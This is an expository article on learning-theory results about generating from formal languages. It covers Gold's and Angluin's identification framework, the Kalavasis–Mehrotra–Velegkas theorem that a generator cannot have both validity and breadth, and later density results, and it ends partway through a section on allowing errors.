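# The trade-off between hallucination and mode collapse in language generation: the theorem of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas

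## 1967 to April 2024: identifying a language and generating from it

In November 2024, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, three computer scientists at Yale, proved a limit on what a program can learn about a language from correct examples alone. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, they showed that for most infinite lists of candidate languages, a large class of generators must either keep producing invalid strings, which they call hallucination, or lose the ability to produce some valid ones, which they call mode collapse. The result drew attention because the class includes every program that writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, as large language models do, and because it answered a question that Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) had left open seven months earlier in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

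### Gold's game

Both papers build on a model that E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold wanted "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'", a phrase quoted at the start of the survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007). In the model, a language is a set of strings, and a string is valid if it is in the set and invalid otherwise. The model doesn't specify what makes a string valid, so "valid" can stand for grammatical, true, or any other standard a speaker has to meet. Gold allowed finite languages too, but the later work on generation needs infinite ones, because a generator that must keep producing new strings would eventually run out in a finite language.

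The game has two players, and both know a list of candidate languages, the collection. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning that one could number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order and with any repeats, so long as every string of K turns up sooner or later. Such a stream is an enumeration of K. It contains no invalid strings at all. (Gold also studied a version with labelled invalid examples, which is far easier for the learner.)

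After each example, the learner guesses which language on the list is K. It can check whether a string belongs to any given language on the list, but it cannot ask whether a string belongs to K, and it is never told whether a guess was right. The learner identifies K in the limit if all its guesses are correct from some finite step on. It identifies the collection if it does this for every target language in the collection and every enumeration of that language.

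A learner can succeed without ever being able to confirm that its guess is right. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a case with two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings of even length. A learner can guess "even length" until a string of odd length appears and then switch for good. This works whichever candidate is the target, but no number of even-length examples makes the guess certain. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, thinks this looseness makes the model a poor guide to how children learn language. Children learn from ordinary speech within a few years (after some 4.3 million sentences, on one estimate), whereas Gold's learner has no deadline and must cope with even the worst possible stream of examples.

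If the learner in the two-candidate game had first guessed the set of all strings when the target was the even-length strings, it would never have met a counterexample, because every example would also belong to the larger set. This problem, called overgeneralisation, has long worried linguists. In Johnson's description, a child who began with a version of English that also allowed "Kicked Mary the boy" would hear only ordinary English sentences, all of them compatible with the mistake.

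Trying the smaller candidate first solves the problem when there are only two, but when there are infinitely many, there may be no good order to try them in.

### Tell-tale sets

Let the strings be integers, and let the list be Z, R_0, R_1, R_2, ..., where Z is the set of all integers and R_i = {-i, -i+1, -i+2, ...} is the ray that starts at -i and runs upward for ever. So R_0 is 0, 1, 2 and onward, and R_3 starts at -3. Each ray lies inside the next, and all of them lie inside Z. (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, use a version of this list and credit it to Moses Charikar and Chirag Pabbaraju.)

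Suppose the learner always guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples so far. If Z comes first, the learner picks it and never changes its guess. Moving Z further down doesn't help, because infinitely many rays still come after any finite position. If the target is one of those rays, the learner settles on an earlier candidate that is too large.

More sophisticated learners fail as well. The adversary shows 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on until the learner names R_0. A learner that can identify R_0 must do so at some point, since the stream may be an enumeration of R_0. The adversary then shows -1 and continues upward until the learner names R_1, then shows -2, and so on. If the learner never names one of these rays when the adversary is waiting for it, it has failed on that ray. If it always does, the stream contains every integer, so the target was Z, and the learner has named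 a wrong candidate infinitely often. Kleinberg and Mullainathan apply this argument to arithmetic progressions, and Johnson applies it to any growing chain of languages listed together with their union. The argument holds regardless of the learner's memory, computing power or built-in preferences. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages are nested, not from how complicated any one of them is, a point that Johnson finds cognitive scientists repeatedly getting wrong.

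In 1980 Dana Angluin showed that a collection can be identified exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale set. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L, that is, a part of L smaller than the whole. This condition removes the danger of overgeneralisation when the learner guesses L after all of T has appeared in the stream. Either L is the target, or the target contains some string outside L, which will eventually appear and show that the guess is wrong.

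The learner therefore names the first candidate on the list that fits the sample and whose tell-tale set has already appeared in full. If a wrong candidate listed before K lacks some string of K, it stops fitting the sample once that string appears. If it contains all of K and more, then by definition its tell-tale set cannot lie wholly inside K, so the set never appears in full and the learner never names that candidate. Only finitely many candidates come before K, so the learner eventually rejects them all and names K. If the learner is a computer program, it must also be able to list the tell-tale sets. Angluin also proved the converse, that no learner can identify a collection that breaks the condition.

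Each ray R_i has a tell-tale set, the single number -i, because the only candidates containing -i are R_i itself, the longer rays and Z, and none of these is a proper subset of R_i. Z has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member and so lies inside some ray, which is a proper subset of Z. A collection cannot be identified if even one of its languages lacks a tell-tale set. Without Z, identification is easy, because the learner can name the shortest ray that contains every number seen so far.

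Many familiar collections fail in the same way. One is the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise, and which are among the simplest infinite families in computer science. The set of all strings over the letters a and b is regular, but it has no tell-tale set. For any finite set T of these strings, adding every string made up only of a's gives an infinite regular language that contains T but leaves out most strings, so T is not a tell-tale set. The context-free languages, whose grammars can describe nested brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages, include all the regular languages, so they fail too.

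Every finite collection of languages satisfies the condition. A tell-tale set for a language L can be formed by taking, for each candidate that is a proper subset of L, one string of L that the candidate lacks. Some infinite collections satisfy the condition too. As Lange and colleagues recount, Angluin showed that a learner can identify the pattern languages, each of which consists of the strings that match a template of fixed letters and blanks. Still, the condition is demanding, and for decades the usual conclusion was that learning a language from valid examples alone is hopeless without strong assumptions about the candidates or the statistics of the examples.

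### Generating without identifying

In April 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task from naming K to outputting a string that belongs to K and has not yet appeared. The learner generates in the limit if, from some finite step on, all its outputs are such strings. They proved that one algorithm does this for every countable collection of languages, including those that no learner can identify.

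The list of rays shows why generation is easier than identification. After a single example, say 4, the numbers 5, 6, 7 and so on must be valid, because every candidate that contains 4 contains them. A generator can output them forever without determining whether the target is Z or a ray. In general, an unseen string is safe if it belongs to every candidate consistent with the examples. This rule is enough for a finite collection, because infinitely many strings are safe after a number of distinct examples that can be fixed in advance. Identification has no such bound, as the even-length example shows.

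With infinitely many candidates, the safe set can be empty. Suppose each candidate is an infinite increasing arithmetic progression plus any finite set of stray integers. All the integers seen so far could be strays, so no unseen integer belongs to every candidate that fits, and a generator has to risk outputting an integer outside the true language. The general algorithm takes these risks in an order that ensures it eventually stops making errors. At step t it does the following.

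1. It takes the first t candidates on the list and discards those that do not contain every example so far.
2. It calls one of the remaining candidates critical if that candidate lies inside every earlier one that also remains.
3. It outputs an unseen string from the last critical candidate.

Only finitely many candidates come before K. Each one that lacks a string of K is eliminated once the stream shows that string, so all of them are gone after finitely many steps. From then on, every surviving candidate before K contains K, which makes K critical permanently. Critical candidates are nested, each contained in the ones before it. Once K is critical, the last critical candidate is therefore either K or a subset of K, so the algorithm's output is valid even though it never identifies which critical candidate is K.

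No program that can only check individual strings can decide, in general, whether one infinite language lies inside another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by comparing the candidates on a finite list of strings that they gradually lengthen. They also prove a version of their result with prompts, in which the output must begin with a given string. This version assumes that every candidate contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt.

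When the algorithm runs on Z, R_0, R_1, ... with a stream that begins 4, -1, 2, it considers Z, R_0 and R_1 at step three. It rules out R_0, which lacks -1. Z is critical because no candidate comes before it, and R_1 is critical because it lies inside Z, so the algorithm generates from R_1. The table continues the stream with -3, 0 and 7.

| Step | New example | Last candidate considered | Candidates that fit | Critical | Generates from |
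|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Z | Z | Z | Z |
| 2 | -1 | R_0 | Z | Z | Z |
| 3 | 2 | R_1 | Z, R_1 | Z, R_1 | R_1 |
| 4 | -3 | R_2 | Z | Z | Z |
| 5 | 0 | R_3 | Z, R_3 | Z, R_3 | R_3 |
| 6 | 7 | R_4 | Z, R_3, R_4 | Z, R_3 | R_3 |

At step four, the example -3 rules out R_1. The ray R_3 would fit but is not yet among the first four candidates, so the algorithm falls back on Z for one step. At step six, R_4 fits but is not critical because it is larger than R_3.

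### What the algorithm leaves out

The published algorithm outputs one string at each step. To study how much of the target it covers, we can have it choose at random among all the unseen strings of the last critical candidate. The same proof still shows that its outputs are eventually valid.

Suppose the target is a ray, such as R_3. Once -3 has appeared and the algorithm has reached step five, R_3 is the last critical candidate from then on. The generator can then produce every unseen member of R_3 and nothing else.

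Suppose the target is Z and the stream is 0, 1, -1, 2, -2 and so on. From the second step, the last critical candidate is always the ray that starts at the smallest integer so far. After a thousand examples that integer is -499, so the generator cannot produce -500 or anything below it. More examples lower the boundary, but infinitely many valid integers always lie below it. The generator misses nothing if the smallest example falls so fast that the matching ray is never among the first t candidates at step t, because then only Z is critical. If the algorithm applied the same rule to the whole list instead of the first t candidates, it would choose a ray after every finite sample and miss infinitely many integers, whatever the order of the examples.

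Generating from the first critical candidate, which here is always Z, would not repair the rule. The generator would cover the whole target if the target is Z, but if the target is a ray, it would produce invalid integers forever.

The generator's range at least grows as examples come in on this list, but on others it shrinks. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe their algorithm as working from ever thinner parts of K, and Kalavasis and colleagues note that for many collections the number of valid strings it omits grows without bound. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the invalid outputs of the early steps to hallucination and the narrowing of the later ones to mode collapse, a name that comes from image generators that kept producing a few kinds of picture.

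Their algorithm achieves validity by giving up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ended their paper by asking whether this sacrifice is "essentially necessary for any method that achieves language generation in the limit". The results of Gold and Angluin do not directly answer this question, because a generator never has to identify a language.

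## November and December 2024: the impossibility theorem and its proof

In November 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues answered this question for a large class of generators. They showed that no generator in this class can achieve both validity and breadth on a collection that no learner can identify. In December the same three researchers extended the result to all generators, while two computer scientists at Stanford worked on the same problem in parallel.

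### Consistency and breadth

Kalavasis and colleagues separate training from generating, because an algorithm that outputs a single string at each step has no breadth to measure. A generating algorithm takes n examples and returns a generator, a program that produces a random string each time it runs. The generator's support is the set of strings it produces with positive probability.

They also replace the adversary's stream with independent random draws from a fixed distribution P that the learner does not know. The support of P is exactly the target K, so P gives positive probability to every valid string and to no others. Angluin introduced this version of Gold's game in 1988.

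Let S be the sample of n examples, G_n the generator trained on it, and K \ S the strings of K that are not in the sample. The algorithm is consistent if, for every target in the collection and every such distribution,

Pr[supp(G_n) ⊆ K \ S] → 1 as n → ∞,

and it has breadth if

Pr[supp(G_n) ⊇ K \ S] → 1 as n → ∞.

An algorithm that fails the first requirement hallucinates, and one that fails the second suffers from mode collapse. In the theorems below, an algorithm "generates with breadth" if it meets both, so that its support equals K \ S with probability approaching one. Whether the generator may repeat its training examples makes no difference, because one can add them by flipping a coin before each run and outputting a random training example on heads, or remove them by rerunning the generator until it outputs something new.

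The definition of breadth comes from work on generative adversarial networks, the image generators behind the term mode collapse. In 2017 Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou described the problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖G) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/G(x)), summed over all strings x that P can produce.

The divergence KL(P‖G) is infinite if the generator G gives probability zero to even one string x that P can produce, because the ratio P(x)/G(x) is then infinite. Breadth rules this out. The reverse divergence, KL(G‖P), is infinite if G can produce a string that P cannot, which in this setting means an invalid string, and consistency rules that out.

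Neither definition depends on how large the probabilities are. A generator that produces a valid string once in a billion runs still covers that string, and one that produces an invalid string just as rarely still hallucinates.

### The theorem and its restriction

The November theorem applies to generating algorithms with decidable supports. This means that some program can take any generator the algorithm returns and any string, and determine whether the string is in the generator's support. The program does not have to determine whether the string is valid.

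The main result (Theorem 3.3) concerns countable collections that no learner can identify in the limit. It also assumes that the collection is non-trivial, meaning roughly that no algorithm can generate from it before seeing at least two examples. For every such collection:

- no generating algorithm with decidable supports generates with breadth at any rate;
- some generating algorithm with decidable supports generates consistently, but without breadth, with an error of order e^(-n), and no algorithm of any kind has an error that falls faster.

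"At any rate" means at any speed, however slow. For each algorithm in the class, there is a target and a distribution for which the probability that the support differs from K \ S does not tend to zero. If the collection is non-trivial but identifiable, some algorithm in the class generates with breadth, and its error falls almost exponentially.

The list Z, R_0, R_1, ... is trivial in this sense, because every candidate contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, which a generator can output without seeing any examples. The impossibility still holds for this list, because non-triviality is needed only for the limit on speed. The version of the theorem for an adversary's stream (Theorem 3.5) does not assume non-triviality. In that version, no generating algorithm with decidable supports can generate with breadth in the limit from any unidentifiable collection.

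Some generators fall outside the class. One example flips coins to choose a number i and a running time s, with no upper limit on either. It runs the i-th computer program for s steps, then outputs i if the program has stopped and 0 if it has not. Apart from 0, its support consists of the numbers of all the programs that eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide which programs stop.

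A generator that writes one token at a time cannot do this if each step is certain to halt (Theorem 3.4). Before writing each token, it may compute for as long as it needs, flip coins and store information for later steps. But a step that halts for every sequence of coin flips can use only a bounded number of flips, so it has finitely many possible outcomes. A program can therefore check whether the generator can produce a given string by trying every outcome of the first step, keeping those that write the right token, and continuing in the same way to the end of the string.

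For an ordinary language model, the program only has to multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. The string is in the support if the product is positive. This also works for sampling methods that set the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. Kalavasis and colleagues point out that the class includes systems in which a language model calls a code interpreter or another model, because a program can simulate those as well. The proof requires only that the deciding program exist, so nobody has to build it or have access to it.

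### Turning a generator into an identifier

The proof is by contradiction. A generator with breadth could be used to identify the target language, but Angluin's theorem shows that such identification is impossible for these collections.

A generator's outputs alone add little for a learner, because they are more valid strings, which the stream already supplies. Kalavasis and colleagues considered letting the learner ask whether the generator's whole support lies inside a given candidate. This would be enough to identify K, but it is unclear when a program could answer such a question. They found that the learner needs only a much weaker power, to ask whether the generator can produce a particular string. If the generator has breadth, the learner can conclude from a "no" that an unseen string is invalid, which it could never learn from the stream alone. Gold had already shown that a learner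 can identify any countable collection if it receives every possible string with a label saying whether the string belongs to K.

Fix an order of all possible strings, the domain. At step n the learner does the following.

1. It trains the generator on the n examples seen so far.
2. It labels each of the first n strings of the domain "in" if the string is in the support or the sample, and "out" otherwise.
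3. It names the first of the first n candidates that agrees with all n labels. If none agrees, it guesses arbitrarily.

Once the generator has reached exact breadth, its support and the sample together make up K, so every label is correct. Earlier labels may have been wrong, but the learner starts over at each step, so those errors don't affect its later answers. Only finitely many candidates come before K on the list, and each one that differs from K does so on some string in the domain. Once n has passed the positions of all these strings, the learner names K and never changes its answer.

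Suppose the target is R_3, the domain order is 0, -1, 1, -2, 2, -3, 3, -4 and so on, and the generator already covers R_3 exactly.

| n | New string | Label | Candidates it rules out | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | in | none | Z |
| 2 | -1 | in | R_0 | Z |
| 3 | 1 | in | none | Z |
| 4 | -2 | in | R_1 | Z |
| 5 | 2 | in | none | Z |
| 6 | -3 | in | R_2 | Z |
| 7 | 3 | in | none | Z |
| 8 | -4 | out | Z, R_4, R_5 and all longer rays | R_3 |

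The learner can reject Z at n = 8 only because the generator cannot produce -4; valid examples alone could never have ruled Z out. If the target is Z, every label is "in" and the learner always answers Z. The learner would therefore identify every language on the list, including Z, which has no tell-tale set. No learner can do that, so no generator with decidable supports can have exact breadth on this list.

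The converse is easier to prove. If a learner can identify the collection, a generator can take the learner's current guess, pick a number n at random and output the nth unseen string in the guessed language. Once the guess is correct and stays correct, the generator has exact breadth.

### Why random examples do not help

Random examples could make the task easier than examples from an adversary, who can present them in the least helpful order. This happens in some classification problems, where a learner sorts items into two classes. For example, an adversary can force endless mistakes on a learner looking for an unknown cut-off point on the number line, but the same problem is easy with random data.

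To find out whether something similar happens with languages, Kalavasis and colleagues studied how fast the error can fall. An algorithm achieves rate R if, for every valid distribution P, there are constants C and c such that its probability of error after n examples is at most C·R(cn). The constants may depend on P.

The rays without Z show why they have to. If the target is R_3, a learner that outputs the shortest ray containing every example so far is wrong only until -3 appears. If -3 has probability p, the chance of error after n examples is (1 - p)^n, which falls exponentially. After 100 examples, that chance is about 1 in 38,000 if p is 0.1, but about 90 per cent if p is 0.001.

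There are only two possibilities for identification (Theorem 3.1), except for collections so simple that a single example always settles the answer. If the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, then for any function g that grows more slowly than n, some learner's error falls at the rate e^(-g(n)), and no learner's error falls faster than e^(-n). If the collection does not satisfy the condition, no learner's error tends to zero for every distribution.

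The negative half is the difficult part. Angluin showed in 1988 that, for an unidentifiable collection and any learner, there is some distribution on which the learner fails to settle on a correct position in the list with probability at least one third. This left open the possibility that the learner keeps switching between several positions where the same correct language appears. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened the result by showing that, with probability at least one third, the learner names a wrong language infinitely often.

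Even that does not show that the probability of error at step n stays away from zero. If a learner erred with probability 1/n at each step n, independently of the other steps, its probability of error would tend to zero, but with probability 1 it would err infinitely often.

They closed the gap by boosting, a way of combining many mediocre answers into one reliable answer. Suppose a learner's probability of error eventually stays below some number less than one half. Split the sample into batches, run the learner on each batch and let the answers vote. The majority is then wrong with a probability that falls almost exponentially. (The "almost" is there because the learner cannot tell how large the batches need to be, and has to let them grow slowly with n.)

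Probabilities that fall this fast have a finite sum over all n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the boosted learner would almost surely make only finitely many errors. This contradicts the one-third result. Therefore, no learner's error can tend to zero for every distribution on an unidentifiable collection.

The labelling procedure extends this to generators. Whenever the generator's support equals K \ S, all the labels are correct, and for large enough n, correct labels lead the learner to identify K. The learner therefore errs no more often than the generator, so if the generator's error tended to zero, the learner's would too.

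Without breadth, the error can fall like e^(-n) for every countable collection (Theorem 3.2). Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm achieves this rate without voting across batches. It becomes reliable once a finite number of particular strings have appeared, one for each earlier candidate that lacks part of K, and the chance that any of them is still missing falls exponentially. Voting would not work here, because batches that all generate correctly may produce different strings, and every valid string also counts as a vote for each larger candidate, such as Z.

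### An adversary that defeats every generator

The reduction fails without decidable supports because the learner can no longer compute its labels. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore left open whether a program without a decidable support could combine consistency and breadth on every countable collection. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) showed that no program can. The proof uses the collection consisting of Z and the rays, and applies an argument like Gold's to the program's supports instead of a learner's guesses.

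In the simplest form of the proof, which is for exact breadth, the adversary presents the same kind of stream that defeats every identifier on this list, but it reveals the next negative number when the generator covers the current ray exactly, rather than when a learner names that ray. Examples already shown count as covered. Each wait is a phase, and in every phase the adversary shows at least one new number from the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on.

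If one of these phases never ends, the generator fails on the ray for that phase. If every phase ends, the stream enumerates Z, but at the end of each phase the generator covers only a ray and misses infinitely many negative integers. This happens infinitely often, so the generator fails on Z.

The argument does not require computing the support. A phase ends at a definite moment whether or not any program can detect it, so the argument applies even to generators that no computer could run. Charikar and Pabbaraju also extend it to randomised algorithms that succeed with probability above one half at each late step. At the end of a late phase, two events, covering exactly a ray and covering Z, would each need probability above one half. They would then sometimes happen together, which is impossible.

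Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas first proved their result for a weaker goal, exhaustive generation, in which the algorithm may output a finite number of invalid strings and its earlier outputs count as covered. An algorithm that fails at this weaker goal also fails at exact breadth.

### Exact breadth requires Angluin's condition

The November theorem covered every unidentifiable collection but only some generators. Charikar and Pabbaraju had an argument that covered all generators for one particular collection. In their December paper, Kalavasis and colleagues proved the general result that a countable collection has a generator with exact breadth in the limit if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition.

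The proof uses little about breadth beyond its uniqueness. A property of generators is unique if no generator can have it for two different languages in the collection at the same time. Exact breadth is unique because a support that matches R_3 cannot also match Z. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a generator can achieve a unique property in the limit, for every target language, only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition.

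Suppose the condition fails. Then some language L has no tell-tale set, so for any finite part of L, some candidate contains that part and is a proper subset of L. The adversary shows one string of L, picks such a smaller candidate and lists its strings until the generator has the property for that candidate. By uniqueness, the generator does not then have the property for L. The adversary next reveals the strings of L that it skipped, including at least one outside the smaller candidate. The strings shown so far are still a finite part of L, so another smaller candidate contains them, and the adversary repeats the procedure. If some phase never ends, the generator fails on a smaller candidate. Otherwise the stream lists all of L, and the generator fails on L infinitely often.

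The skipped strings matter when the list contains, for example, Z and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. The adversary might begin with 0 and then list every integer except -1. Once the generator covers exactly those integers, the adversary reveals -1 and starts holding back another unseen integer. At the end of each phase the generator misses only one valid string, which is enough to rule out exact breadth.

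The same proof applies to goals other than breadth. One such goal is that the generator's support differ from K in fewer strings than it does from any other candidate. Another is that its hallucination rate be strictly lower for K than for any other candidate. Both goals allow the support to contain invalid strings and omit valid ones. Both are also unique by definition, so they are impossible on an unidentifiable collection.

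The "if" half of the characterisation needs a qualification for programs, because tell-tale sets can exist even when no program can list them. Charikar and Pabbaraju left open whether their existence alone is enough for exact breadth when the program can check only individual strings. Their existence is enough if the program can also check whether one candidate is a subset of another. Once K's tell-tale set has appeared in the sample, no proper subset of K on the list can fit the sample, so the last critical candidate in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm is eventually K itself.

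Kalavasis and colleagues also remove the restriction on supports when the examples are random, but they only sketch the proof. They combine the generators trained on different batches by repeatedly drawing a string from each until more than two thirds of them produce the same string.

The two groups share the credit for the December results. Charikar and Pabbaraju had the first argument that covered every generator, and both groups then independently saw how to extend it. Charikar and Pabbaraju's revised paper, dated 25 December, also proves that exact breadth requires tell-tale sets, in a proof with much the same phases. The general theorem about unique properties is due to Kalavasis and colleagues. The groups agreed on common terminology and coordinated the release of their papers.

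Li and Zhang (2026), in *GenLimitLib*, present a library of computer-checked results on language generation, written in the programming language Lean. Its more than 124,000 lines cover results from 30 papers, including Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm and Angluin's characterisation of identifiable collections. For the November 2024 paper, Li and Zhang formalised only what they call the "probability-free semantic cores", so the library omits the learning rates and therefore does not contain the full Theorem 3.3. The main text of their paper does not say whether the library includes the December characterisation of exact breadth.

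## December 2024 to November 2026: how much breadth can be kept

Exact breadth is a strict standard because a generator that misses even one valid string fails it. Researchers have since studied what a generator can achieve if it is allowed to miss some strings or to keep making a few mistakes.

### Missing finitely many strings

A generator has approximate breadth if its support contains no invalid strings and misses at most finitely many strings of K. It can miss any finite number, and the number can change from step to step. In December 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a countable collection allows approximate breadth exactly when it satisfies the weak Angluin condition. Under this condition, every language L in the collection has a finite subset T such that any language in the collection that contains T and is a proper subset of L lacks only finitely many strings of L. Angluin's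 original condition is stricter and requires a T that no proper subset of L in the collection contains.

The two conditions differ on the list that consists of Z and, for each integer i, the set of all integers except i. This list meets the weak condition because each of the smaller candidates lacks only one integer, but it fails the original condition because any finite set of integers lies inside infinitely many of them.

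A simple generator achieves approximate breadth on this list. It finds the first integer in the order 0, -1, 1, -2, 2 and so on that has not yet appeared, and can produce every other integer, including old examples. If the target is every integer except 7, all the integers before 7 in this order eventually appear, and from then on the generator covers the target exactly. If the target is Z, the first unseen integer keeps changing, but the generator never misses more than one valid string at a time.

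For other collections that satisfy the weak condition, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm works if it can compare whole languages, because its last critical candidate will then eventually be a subset of K missing at most finitely many of K's strings.

The weaker standard helps with few collections. The list Z, R_0, R_1, ... fails even the weak condition, because every ray is missing infinitely many negative integers. The regular languages also fail it, because each of the smaller languages that prevent the set of all strings over a and b from having a tell-tale set is missing infinitely many strings.

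Kalavasis and colleagues also worked out what happens if the support may contain invalid strings:

| Valid strings missed | No invalid strings | Finitely many invalid strings | Infinitely many invalid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Angluin's condition | Weak condition | Every countable collection |
| Finitely many | Weak condition | Weak condition | Every countable collection |
| Possibly infinitely many, with infinitely many still covered | Every countable collection | Every countable collection | Every countable collection |

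The property in the last column is easy to achieve, because a generator that can produce any string misses nothing. A useful theory therefore has to measure how often errors happen.

The generator for Z and the sets lacking one integer never stops changing its support when the target is Z. A stable generator must stop changing its support after finitely many examples, as a model stops changing once its training has converged. Approximate breadth with a stable generator again requires Angluin's full condition (Theorem 3.15).

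The same list shows why. As in the proof for exact breadth, the adversary withholds one integer at a time, but now it picks one that the generator can still produce. The generator has to drop that integer eventually, because the target may be every integer except that one. The adversary then reveals it and picks another. If this continues forever, the stream includes every integer while the support changes infinitely often. The argument only needs the support to be infinite, so on this list a stable, eventually valid generator cannot guarantee even an infinite range of outputs. The general proof is harder, because a support that already omits several strings can be valid for several smaller candidates in turn before it has to change.

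Kalavasis and colleagues call generation unambiguous when the support is closer to K than to any other candidate. Unambiguous generation requires Angluin's full condition, with or without stability.

### Density over the whole run

Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, let the generator miss infinitely many strings and asked what fraction of K it covers. Put the strings of K in a fixed order, for example by importance, and let O be the set of all valid strings that the generator outputs over the whole run, one per step. The lower density of O in K is

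lim inf |O ∩ {the first N strings of K}| / N, as N → ∞.

If the lower density is 1/2, the fraction eventually stays above any number smaller than 1/2.

Exact breadth, the subject of the impossibility theorem, concerns everything that one trained generator could produce if training stopped now, whereas density takes into account all that a generator actually produces while examples keep arriving. If the target is Z and the generator always generates from the ray that starts at the smallest example so far, each of its supports misses infinitely many integers. But the rays keep extending downward without end, so every integer is eventually included in one, and O can contain a large share of Z.

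A generator can be valid forever and still have density zero, for example by producing only powers of ten when K is the positive integers. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has density zero on some collections. In April 2025 Kleinberg and Wei gave an algorithm that is eventually valid and has lower density at least 1/8 on every countable collection. In November 2025 their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* raised the guarantee to 1/2, which is the best possible.

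No generator can guarantee more than 1/2, even if it knows K from the start. At each step the adversary can show the earliest string of K that neither player has used. It then gets to at least half of the first N strings before the generator does, and those strings no longer count as new. (The adversary must also list the strings the generator took, but it can do this at steps too rare to affect the density.)

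Reaching 1/2 is hard because the generator doesn't know K. Suppose the target is Z, ordered 0, -1, 1, -2, 2 and so on, and the generator always outputs the earliest unused integer in the shortest ray that fits the examples. The adversary first lists non-negative integers until it and the generator have each used about half of the integers from 0 to N. It then lists -1, -2 and so on down to -N, and each time the generator can only reply with an integer above N. The generator has then output about N/2 of the first 2N + 1 integers in the order, or about one quarter.

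Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Language Generation Made Simple*, avoid this with a small change to Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm. There is a computer-checked version of their proof of the 1/2 guarantee. The algorithm considers one more candidate only after its current choice has survived a waiting period, and the waiting periods grow exponentially, so after N steps it is considering only about log N candidates. In the example, the adversary can therefore win only about log N negative integers before it has ruled out every ray under consideration. The generator then falls back on Z and competes for the remaining negative integers on equal terms. If the target is a ray, the algorithm eventually reaches that ray and stays there, so falling back on Z causes only finitely many errors.

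The figure of 1/2 depends on what the adversary and the generator are allowed to do. If the adversary must fix its stream before seeing any of the generator's outputs, Cai and colleagues show that a randomised generator can reach 1 - 1/e, or about 63 per cent. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) shows that a generator can reach density 1 if some fixed fraction of its outputs, however small, may be repeats. It can use those outputs to copy the examples, which eventually include every string of K. The limit of 1/2 therefore comes from the requirement that outputs be new, and has little to do with uncertainty about K.

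### Gaps that an average hides

High density does not rule out large gaps. If we remove the stretch from 2^k to 2^k + k from the positive integers for every k, the remaining set has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, April 2026) studies lower Banach density, a measure that detects such gaps. It takes the lowest fraction covered over all long stretches of K, wherever they begin. The motivation comes from embeddings, which represent texts as points in space and place related texts close together. A long gap could then mean that a generator almost never produces text on some topic or in some style.

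This local kind of breadth cannot be guaranteed for every collection. Kleinberg and Wei construct a countable collection on which every eventually valid generator can leave arbitrarily long stretches of K almost uncovered, so that its output has lower Banach density zero.

They also give a topological condition that prevents this, which amounts to using tell-tale sets repeatedly. Each round removes every language that has a tell-tale set when compared with the languages still in the collection. If this empties the collection after finitely many rounds, the collection has finite Cantor–Bendixson rank, and some generator covers half of every long stretch in the limit. The list Z, R_0, R_1, ... takes two rounds: the first removes all the rays, and the second removes Z, which is then the only language left. The collection of infinite regular languages never loses a member, because any finite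 part of such a language is also contained in a smaller infinite regular language, so the guarantee doesn't cover this collection.

Finite rank is sufficient but not necessary. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, November 2026) gives the exact optimum for every target in every countable collection whose strings lie on a line. A single generator achieves the optimum for all the targets at once, and every value from 0 to 1/2 is the optimum for some target in some collection.

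The optimum comes from a bound on what a generator can secure as the adversary works through a chain of candidates K = L_0 ⊋ L_1 ⊋ ... ⊋ L_r. The adversary begins with strings of L_r only, and the generator must eventually stay inside L_r, which may be the target. The adversary then moves outward one layer at a time. The innermost layer D_r is L_r itself, and each other layer D_i consists of the strings in L_i that are not in L_(i+1). The adversary always takes the first string of a new layer, because until then the generator cannot safely use that layer. After that, the two can take turns. If a stretch J contains m strings of a layer, the generator can secure at most m/2 of them, rounded down, so its share of J is at most

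(1/|J|) Σ ⌊|D_i ∩ J| / 2⌋, summed over all layers.

Suppose J contains twelve strings. If they fall into three layers of four, the generator can secure six, or half. With four layers of three it can secure only four, or a third, and with twelve layers of one it can secure none. A long chain is therefore harmless if its layers are thick wherever they meet J. The optimum for K is the share the generator can still secure in long stretches when the adversary uses the worst chains that no finite set of examples can rule out.

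In two or more dimensions, where boxes replace stretches, one generator may not be best for every target. Kleinberg and Wei construct a collection that includes a language K_0. One generator guarantees a density of 1/4 if K_0 is the target, and another guarantees 1/2 for every other target. But if a single generator guarantees x for K_0 and y for all the others, then x + y ≤ 1/2, so a generator that guarantees 1/2 for the others cannot guarantee a positive density for K_0.

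### Allowing errors

All these density guarantees require the generator to stop making errors at some point. Kalavasis and colleagues had asked in 2024 what fraction of the target's probability mass a generator must miss, at minimum, if it may keep hallucinating at a given rate.

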